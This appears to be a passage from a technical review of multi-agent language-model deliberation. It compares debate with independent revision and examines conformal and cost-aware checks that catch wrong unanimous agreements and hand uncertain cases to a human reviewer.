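A debate lets each agent reconsider the question and see other agents' answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna separated these two effects. They ran teams of ten copies of a small model for three rounds, then took the most common answer. In the debate version, each agent saw its own previous answer and the other nine agents' answers, confidence and shortened reasoning.

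In the version without communication, each agent got a revision prompt with the same structure and its own previous answer, but nothing from the others. A third version added other agents' reasoning about unrelated problems, to test whether extra text alone changes the results.

The questions were arithmetic problems with unusually large numbers (GSM-Hard) and difficult multiple-choice questions from subjects such as physics and accounting (MMLU-Hard). The table shows the share of correct answers.

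| Model and questions | One agent, one answer | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Hard | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
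| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Hard | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

On the arithmetic problems, Qwen agents that revised alone and then voted did slightly better than agents that debated, and they used 5,396 tokens (pieces of text) per problem instead of 18,240. Both methods did much better than a single answer. For Llama, the differences between debate and revising alone were not statistically significant. In five of the six rows, reasoning about unrelated problems led to higher accuracy than reasoning about the question itself.

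The agents in Li, Liu and Yuen's debates might therefore have made many of the same corrections even if they had not read each other's answers. Hao and colleagues' results also suggest this, since the vote was no more accurate when agents shared their reasoning than when they reconsidered alone.

Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute much of the harm to conformity, reporting that Qwen agents adopted the most common answer among the others in 85.5% of cases on MMLU-Hard. That figure is hard to interpret because, on average, 87.2% of a team's agents already gave the same answer before the debate, so an agent that kept its answer would usually match the majority.

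Changes from right to wrong are more informative, and their frequency differs greatly between models. On the arithmetic problems, Qwen agents made such changes between rounds at nearly the same rate when debating (6.9%) as when revising alone (6.2%). Ministral agents made them 70.0% of the time when debating. But Ministral teams agreed less in debate than when their agents worked alone, so the agents were not simply following a majority. The longer prompts seem to have caused the errors.

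Debate did remove minority answers, including right ones. At the end of the MMLU-Hard debates, at least one Qwen agent had the right answer for 74.3% of the questions, compared with 87.7% when the agents revised alone. Some of those right answers must be lucky guesses, since ten agents were choosing among four options. Even so, separate answers leave more right answers for a later check to find. A vote alone would not recover them, because only the most common answer counts. If the booking agents had answered separately, the clinic agent's "reject" would have stayed in the list of answers but still lost by two votes to one.

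Debate was still no more accurate than revising alone when each Qwen agent saw two other agents' answers instead of nine. With more random variation in the agents' answers, debate scored higher once, on MMLU-Hard, with 61.7% against 60.0% for revising alone, but that difference could be due to chance.

A single agent with more room to reason can use even fewer tokens. Bertalanič and Fortuna let one Qwen agent write up to ten times the usual length and told it to check its work. It matched the isolated team's 66.7% on MMLU-Hard using 619 tokens. The same approach lowered Ministral's accuracy on the arithmetic problems to 18.7%.

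The researchers also ran a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, on the arithmetic problems. It scored 58.6% in debate and 63.0% when its agents revised alone. They did not test models that reason at length before answering, which are now used for most difficult work. All their agents also had the same information. In a hidden-profile task, where the necessary facts are split among agents, an agent revising alone can succeed only if it guesses the facts it lacks, so these results are not evidence against sharing information.

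### Choosing among separate answers

A group can have one model read all the separate answers and choose the best, instead of voting. *DeliberationBench* (Kaushal and Singh, 2026) compared this with three more elaborate procedures on 270 questions. In each procedure, five small models from different companies each wrote a draft answer, and the procedure then chose one.

| How the procedure chose a draft | Win rate | Average tokens |
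|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o compared all five directly | 82.5% | 6,400 |
| GPT-4o-mini ranked them without knowing which model wrote which | 3.2% | 6,323 |
| An agent scored them on several criteria | 0.6% | 8,346 |
| Agents defended the drafts in a debate, and GPT-4o chose | 13.8% | 15,884 |

Direct choice seems to have won overwhelmingly, but the scoring favoured it. GPT-4o both made the direct choice and judged the results, so it was partly judging its own preferences. A second judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, agreed with GPT-4o in 68.4% of comparisons. The win rates add up to about 100% across the four procedures, although Kaushal and Singh describe comparing each procedure separately with direct choice. The paper reports which answers the judge preferred but not how many were correct, even though the questions had reference answers.

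These procedures also differ from the deliberations in most other studies, because the models that wrote the drafts never revised them. The results suggest that debating finished answers adds little for a capable judge that can read them all, but they do not show whether discussion would have improved the drafts. A judge that must choose one draft would also have to leave out any requirement that appeared only in another.

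### Discussing together but deciding separately

Some groups do not need a single answer. *The Hidden Strength of Disagreement* (Wu and Ito, 2025) studies implicit consensus, in which agents exchange messages and then each choose their own action. It compares this with explicit consensus, in which a majority vote or an instruction commits every agent to the same action.

In their main test, each agent controls a drone on a grid of 100 cells where disasters appear and change. Reports about the disasters can be incomplete or contradictory. The researchers measured coverage, the share of disaster cells with at least one drone, and delay, the average number of rounds before a drone reaches a new severe disaster.

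| How the drones choose their cells | Coverage | Delay, in rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Discuss, then all go to the cell that wins the vote | 67.9% | 1.32 |
| Choose at random | 75.4% | 0.17 |
| Decide separately without any discussion | 84.3% | 0.25 |
| Discuss with identical roles, then decide separately | 89.2% | 0.32 |
| Discuss with different roles, then decide separately | 95.2% | 0.22 |

The vote did worse than choosing at random because the task favours separate decisions. A team that sends every drone to one cell cannot deal with two disasters at once. Letting drones go to different places, even without discussion, accounted for more than half of the improvement from 67.9% to 95.2%.

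Discussion still helped, raising coverage from 84.3% to 95.2% when the agents were free to act differently. In one exchange, an agent decided to check a possible new fire because the others were already heading for another sector. Wu and Ito also found that coverage peaked when the drones' choices differed moderately, averaging about 2 to 3.5 cells from the most popular cell. Separate decisions also did better in their two other tests, on containing misinformation and contributing to a public good.

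The hospital has to approve or reject the plan as a whole, so it cannot use this method for its final decision. But it could use the method beforehand, by having the three agents discuss the plan and then separately investigate different risks instead of voting on which risk to investigate.

### Mixed models and anonymous answers

Mixing models has produced only small measured gains, though agents running on different models might miss different things. In Yao and colleagues' tests, replacing one of three Qwen3 debaters with a Llama agent raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 72.1% to 73.0%. With only two debaters, the mixed pair did slightly worse than two Qwen3 agents. Wu and Ito's mixed teams of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini agents had coverage between that of the two single-model teams, which is what averaging the models' abilities would produce. None of these tests measured whether mixed groups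 notice more requirements, which is where differences in what agents miss should matter most.

Hiding who gave an answer might reduce deference to a prominent agent. In DeliberationBench, the ranking without model names did poorly, but it also used a weaker model to make the choice, so the result is weak evidence about anonymity. Bertalanič and Fortuna's agents saw each other only as numbered team members and answered simultaneously, each reading only the previous round. Their debate still did no better than revising alone. If repetition is what sways agents, as Hu and Qu's experiment suggests, removing names will not help much.

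Anonymity can have unexpected drawbacks for people. Lee and colleagues studied 24 groups, each with three participants in senior roles and one in a junior role. In one condition, a language model regularly added its own counterarguments to the discussion. In another, the junior member could also send it objections privately, which it reworded and posted as its own. The counterarguments improved the atmosphere and made participants more satisfied. When the model relayed their objections, junior members participated more but felt less safe speaking up and were less satisfied.

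The closest equivalent for language models is Mansuri and colleagues' test of publishing private answers, which helped only one of four models. Relaying private objections can help only if an agent still objects.

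## Can stopping rules and checks on the vote catch a false agreement?

Many procedures end a discussion as soon as all agents agree. This saves time, but the discussion ends whether the agents each found the right answer or talked one another into a wrong one. *Diagnostic Study of LLM Multi-Agent Debates* argues that pushing a group towards agreement makes things worse when the agreement comes from sycophancy or one dominant agent.

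In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how often discussion leads agents to agree on a wrong answer. Three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B) independently answered MMLU-Pro questions in eight subjects, then discussed them for three rounds. The agents initially disagreed on 1,963 of the 4,158 test questions. By the third round, 469 of these discussions (23.9%) had reached unanimous agreement on a wrong answer, 278 of them in the first exchange. The share that ended in wrong agreement ranged from 12.1% in mathematics to 34.8% in law.

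Most agreements were still correct. By subtraction, at least 1,356 of the disputed questions ended in unanimous agreement on the right answer, so a group that never trusted agreement would lose many correct answers. Including the questions on which the agents agreed from the start, 4,020 discussions ended unanimously. Of those answers, 586 (14.6%) were wrong, and a rule that stops at unanimity cannot distinguish them from the correct ones.

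### Keeping more than one answer in play

Wang and colleagues leave the discussion as it is and add a check on its result. The check uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that decides from solved cases how many answers to keep under consideration. It has four steps:

1. Each agent states a probability for every possible answer, and a program averages them.
2. For each of n solved questions, the program subtracts the average probability of the right answer from 1. A score near 1 means that the group had almost ruled out the right answer. The program sorts the scores from lowest to highest and picks the one in position k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here α is the share of misses the user will accept, and the chosen score is called q.
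3. On a new question, the program keeps every answer whose average probability is at least 1 − q.
4. If one answer remains, the system acts on it. If several remain, a person chooses among them, and if none does, a person reviews the whole case.

Suppose a user accepts 5% misses and has 99 solved questions. Then k = 100 × 0.95 = 95, so q is the 95th lowest of the 99 scores. Let q be 0.973, the value Wang and colleagues obtained for physics in the last round. An answer then stays in play if its average probability is at least 0.027. Three agents give these probabilities for a new question:

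| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Agent 2 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Agent 3 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Average | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

All three agents choose A, so a unanimity rule would stop the deliberation here. The check keeps both A and B and passes them to a person. In mathematics, q was 0.740, so the cutoff was 0.26. With the same probabilities, only A would remain at that cutoff, and the system would act on it.

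Handing a case to a person also avoids the forced decisions that ended about half of the sessions in Prakash's procedure.

### How many wrong agreements the check catches

The table shows what the check did with the unanimous answers at the end of the discussion, with α set to 0.05.

| Subject | Wrong agreements | Wrong agreements flagged | Right agreements held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 162 | 97.5% | 95.9% |
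| Engineering | 83 | 88.0% | 41.1% |
| Psychology | 68 | 91.2% | 43.3% |
| Health | 67 | 88.1% | 69.3% |
| Chemistry | 63 | 82.5% | 18.8% |
| Physics | 58 | 70.7% | 8.4% |
| Economics | 50 | 62.0% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics | 35 | 11.4% | 0.6% |
| All | 586 | 81.9% | 31.9% |

Overall, the check flagged 480 of the 586 wrong agreements, but it also flagged about 1,100 of the 3,434 right ones. A person would have to review all the flagged agreements, about seven in ten of which were right. About 4% of the unflagged agreements were wrong, compared with 14.6% of all agreements.

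The check separated right from wrong agreements well in chemistry and physics. In law, it flagged nearly everything, which is safe but hardly better than sending every question to a lawyer. In mathematics, it missed 31 of the 35 wrong agreements. The agents were already right on about 94% of the mathematics questions, so keeping only their top answer nearly met the 95% target and left little need for the calibration to keep a second one. The check can therefore miss wrong agreements most easily in subjects where the agents are usually right.

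A much simpler rule, which needs no solved cases, did almost as well. When the system acted only if the top answer had an average probability of at least 0.95, it flagged 79.4% of the wrong agreements and held back 26.8% of the right ones. In mathematics, it flagged 60.0% of the wrong agreements and held back only 6.3% of the right ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not clearly better at catching errors. Its advantages are a list of plausible answers for the reviewer and a statistical guarantee for that list.

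Both rules depend on the agents still giving some probability to other answers. By contrast, Pitre and colleagues designed their early-warning model to predict hasty agreement from the pattern of answers, whether or not the agreement was correct.

### What the guarantee covers

With α at 0.05, the set of remaining answers contains the right one at least 95% of the time, on average, for questions that resemble the solved ones. This holds even if the agents estimate probabilities badly, although bad estimates tend to leave more answers in the set.

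The guarantee can hold even if the system is right less than 95% of the time when it acts. Suppose that out of 100 questions, the set contains a single answer for 40 and several answers for 60. The set misses the right answer five times, which meets the target. But if all five misses fall among the 40 questions on which the system acts, it is right on only 35 of them, or 87.5%. If the calibration pools different subjects or types of case, the average can also hide a higher miss rate in one of them.

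New questions must also come from the same source as the solved ones, and the agents must work in the same way, so changing a model in the group requires a new calibration. When Wang and colleagues replaced Qwen-3 32B with Amazon's Nova Pro and recalibrated, the sets for physics contained the right answer only 90.5% to 92.6% of the time. This was the clearest shortfall in their tests, though some shortfall can arise by chance in a finite sample.

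The guarantee applies to a round chosen in advance. It does not cover a system that checks after every round and acts as soon as one answer remains, because that system has several chances to act on a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues tested this kind of early stopping. On the questions it settled before the last round, accuracy ranged from 90.0% to 96.8% across subjects, compared with 67.9% to 94.9% for stopping at unanimity. The improvement comes from choosing which questions to answer, not from better reasoning by the agents. In law, where the improvement was largest, the system settled only 6.2% of the questions, including those settled in the last round.

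Asking for more certainty can make the check useless. With α at 0.01, the sets generally grew during the discussion, and in law they averaged 9.2 of the ten possible answers after the last round. Discussion makes agents more confident even when they are wrong, so on the calibration questions where they do worst, the right answer has almost no probability left. The cutoff must fall close to zero to include those answers, so almost every answer passes.

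Several of the same researchers propose a more local test in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues). The system compares the discussion so far with the most similar solved discussions and calculates a lower bound on the chance that the current answer is right. It acts only if that bound is above a threshold the user sets. For example, if the answer was right in 45 of 50 similar discussions, the observed rate is 90%, but a cautious lower bound is about 80%. If the user requires 85%, the system passes the case to a person.

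### Controlling the discussion before it ends

A check on the final probabilities cannot reveal a fact that an agent never shared. *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), a system for hidden-profile tasks, tries to draw out such facts before the group votes. Its controller decides what kind of message should come next but does not answer the question itself.

After each message, every agent reports its probabilities for the possible answers. A program then calculates six measures: how uncertain the group is, how much its members disagree, how repetitive the last message was, how much new evidence it added, how long the discussion has become, and whether the agreement looks premature. The last measure is:

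P = p × (1 − G)

Here p is the average probability of the leading answer and G is a score from 0 to 1 for new evidence in the last message. The formula applies only if p is above 0.70, G is below 0.30, and the group has exchanged fewer than K + 2 messages, where K is the number of possible answers. Otherwise P is 0. If a group choosing among three options gives one of them an average probability of 0.80 after three messages, and the last message scored 0.10 for new evidence, then P = 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72. From the fifth message on, P would be 0 for the same values of p and G.

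The program combines the six measures into a single loss, where lower is better. The controller then has an agent challenge the leading answer, clarify a disagreement, share a new fact, or contribute because it has spoken little. For the first two actions, the program picks the agent whose probabilities differ most from the group's average. For the other two, it picks the agent that has spoken least. Some controllers can also call a vote. At the end, each agent votes separately, and stated confidence breaks ties.

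Before the chosen action takes effect, the program tries every available action on a copy of the discussion and compares the resulting losses. An action's regret is how much its loss exceeds that of the best alternative. If the regret exceeds a threshold calibrated on earlier discussions, the program switches to the best action. With four agents, these trials take at least 20 model calls per round, which the paper's measure of communication leaves out because it counts only the words in the transcript. Since the program has already tried every action, it could simply take the best one each time.

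On HiddenBench, a controller with fixed rules averaged 83% accuracy across twelve models, compared with 26% when agents simply took turns and about 70% when agents had all the facts but did not discuss them. Babu and colleagues attribute the gain to the controller's choice of actions. But the controller's instructions also repeatedly prompt agents for facts that support or rule out an option, and the comparison with taking turns does not separate the two effects. Similar requests in Li and colleagues' short procedure had already worked well on some of these tasks.

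The calibration itself contributed little to accuracy. Averaged over the same twelve models, the fixed-rule controller scored 83.0% with the regret threshold and 82.4% without it, and the controller that could call a vote scored 79.8% with or without it. As Babu and colleagues point out, the guarantee also covers only the loss. In each round, the controller's proposal stays within the calibrated regret threshold with a chosen probability, such as 95%, but the group's final answer can still be wrong.

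### Does stopping early lose facts?

One test suggests that short discussions miss important facts. Over 400 trials with Qwen3-8B, the program picked at random from the actions that met the regret threshold.

| Controller | Average rounds | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Small trained network | 9.87 | 82.75% |
| Language model | 9.54 | 82.75% |
| Language model that can call a vote | 5.43 | 63.00% |
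| Fixed rules | 3.24 | 64.50% |

Babu and colleagues conclude that ending discussions early kept groups from combining their private facts. Choosing actions at random may have made this worse, because a vote could be picked whenever it met the threshold. Stopping did much less damage when the controllers used the same model but chose their own actions, including when to stop. In that test, the fixed rules and the language model without a vote both scored 91.1%, and the other two both scored 86.7%.

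Babu and colleagues also used a language model to generate a second set of tasks about planning group trips. On these, the option to call a vote even raised average accuracy, from 61.5% to 66.8%. Their explanation is that once the relevant facts have been shared, more discussion can reinforce a wrong answer.

The steps before the vote seem to matter more than the number of rounds. When Babu and colleagues removed the action that brings in a quiet agent, accuracy on HiddenBench fell by 13.8 percentage points for the language-model controller that could call a vote, but by only 1.5 points for the one that could not. Removing the request for new facts lowered accuracy by 12.3 and 7.7 points, respectively. A group that can stop early therefore depends more on a step that draws out its quiet members. In the booking discussion, the controller could call on the clinic agent if that agent had spoken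 least, and the agent would have to contribute a fact before the vote.

### When one mistake costs more than another

Some wrong agreements do much more harm than others. Mistaking a heart attack for a strained muscle, for example, is worse than ordering an unnecessary heart test. *When Agreement Becomes Unsafe* presents a controller that aims to keep a group from settling on a diagnosis before it has ruled out the alternatives that would be most harmful to miss.

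The controller, called D-CEM, needs a table for each agent that shows how often it has confused one condition with another in past cases. It also needs the cost of each possible mistake. In each round, it uses the agents' reports and these tables to estimate how likely each condition is, and then finds the most dangerous condition that remains plausible. It combines the remaining disagreement, the expected harm and the lead of the best decision into one number, called energy. There are then four possible steps:

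- While the risk is falling, the discussion continues.
- If a dangerous alternative remains plausible, the controller can ask the agents to address that condition specifically.
- If the energy is low and the best decision has a large lead, the controller approves the diagnosis.
- If the risk stays high and the discussion no longer reduces it, the controller passes the case on.

An invented example shows why unanimity may not be enough. Two agents both report a strained muscle. In past cases, each reported a strain for 90% of patients who had one, but also for 20% of patients who were having a heart attack. If the two conditions were equally likely at the start and the agents make their mistakes independently, the probability of a heart attack is:

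(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.04 / 0.85, or about 4.7%

Suppose that missing a heart attack does 100 units of harm and an unnecessary heart test does 1. Accepting the diagnosis of strain then has an expected harm of about 4.7 units, while the test's is at most 1, so the group should order the test even though both agents agree and are probably right. If the agents always make the same mistakes, the second report adds no information, and the probability of a heart attack is about 18%.

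The paper reports that D-CEM reduced expected costs, dangerous misses and harmful agreement on artificial diagnostic tasks and clinical datasets, while limiting communication. It also proves when the controller can safely approve a diagnosis or stop, but these proofs depend on the costs that someone enters. If a hospital enters the cost of a twelve-hour outage but not the cost of destroying its records, the controller will not protect the records.

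### Overturning a vote of two to one

An agent outvoted by the majority is sometimes right. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) trains a program to decide when the minority should win.

Three agents with different roles (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) each answered 1,754 questions from six sets alone, then debated for two rounds. They ended up split two to one in 686 cases (39.1%), and the minority was right in 175 of those (25.5%). Choosing the minority in exactly these 175 cases would raise accuracy from 74.3% to 84.3%. The other 15.7% of answers would still be wrong, including every unanimous mistake.

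The program uses 22 features of each debate. Ten describe the agents' behaviour, such as whether the minority kept its position and how many endorsements each side's reasoning received. Four describe the votes. The last eight come from GPT-4o, which assesses the arguments without seeing the right answer, for example by noting whether the minority found an error in the majority's reasoning. A model made of many small decision trees then estimates the probability that the minority is right. If the probability is above a threshold, the program chooses the minority's answer.

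The program overturned 48 majorities, 39 correctly and nine wrongly, for a net gain of 30 questions out of 1,754, or 1.71 percentage points. The gain fell short of the 10-point ceiling almost entirely because the program left 136 correct minorities outvoted, which account for 7.75 points of the shortfall. The nine wrong reversals account for the other half a point.

He and colleagues made the program cautious about overturning majorities, because most majorities are right and a wrong reversal lowers accuracy as much as a correct one raises it. Its threshold had to preserve at least 95% of the correct majorities in each set of questions. Always siding with the minority would have lowered accuracy by 19.16 points. When GPT-4o read the debates and picked the winner, it correctly sided with the minority 70 times but overturned 94 correct majorities, for a net loss of 1.37 points.

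A program that overruled the majority more often would also need better evidence, because the features often look the same whether the minority is right or wrong. Given one random case of each kind, the program assigns the correct minority the higher probability about 74% of the time. It did best on mathematical word problems, where it overruled the majority in 11 of the 16 cases in which the minority was right and made no wrong reversals. An agent that points out an arithmetic error leaves a clear trace in the debate. On commonsense questions, where several answers may seem plausible, the program sided with only three of 54 correct minorities and made two wrong reversals.

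Even the 1.71-point gain may be too high, because He and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each set of questions using the same predictions on which they measured the gain. They acknowledge that this can fit chance patterns, especially as one set had only 33 split votes. With a single threshold for all six sets, also chosen on those predictions, the gain was 1.08 points. The gain was positive in all 20 repetitions with different random settings, but these reused the same debates, so they do not show that the thresholds would work on new ones.

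The method also depends on an agent continuing to disagree. If the clinic agent switches to "approve" before the final vote, the program has no minority to rescue.

### Solved cases and a fixed list of answers

All of these methods learn from past cases or depend on settings that someone chose in advance. Wang and colleagues used half of their 8,312 questions for calibration, He and colleagues trained their program on split votes with known answers, and D-CEM needs records of each agent's past mistakes. A hospital that classifies thousands of scans a year could collect enough past cases, but one that replaces its booking system every ten years could not. Decisions about other software would be a poor substitute, since conformal calibration works only if the new case resembles the old ones.

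The solved cases used for calibration can also contain the omission the group is trying to avoid. If earlier reviewers overlooked record retention, agents that also overlook it will score as reliable, and the resulting threshold may let them act alone.

When there are only two possible answers, the conformal check gives a reviewer little information. Suppose the booking agents give "approve" an average probability of 0.94 and "reject" 0.06, and the check keeps both answers. It correctly refers the case to a human, but its list contains every option the hospital started with and gives no reason for the doubt. A reviewer who does not know the eight-year rule could approve the plan just as the agents did.

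The best decision may not be on the list. For example, the hospital could approve the move on condition that the supplier first exports the old bookings to an archive. If the list has only "approve" and "reject", the set of remaining answers can't include this one, and a guarantee that the set includes the right answer applies only to answers on the list. Wang and colleagues suggest that for open questions, agents could first generate possible answers and the check could then filter them. Filtering only removes answers, so someone would still have to think of the archive.
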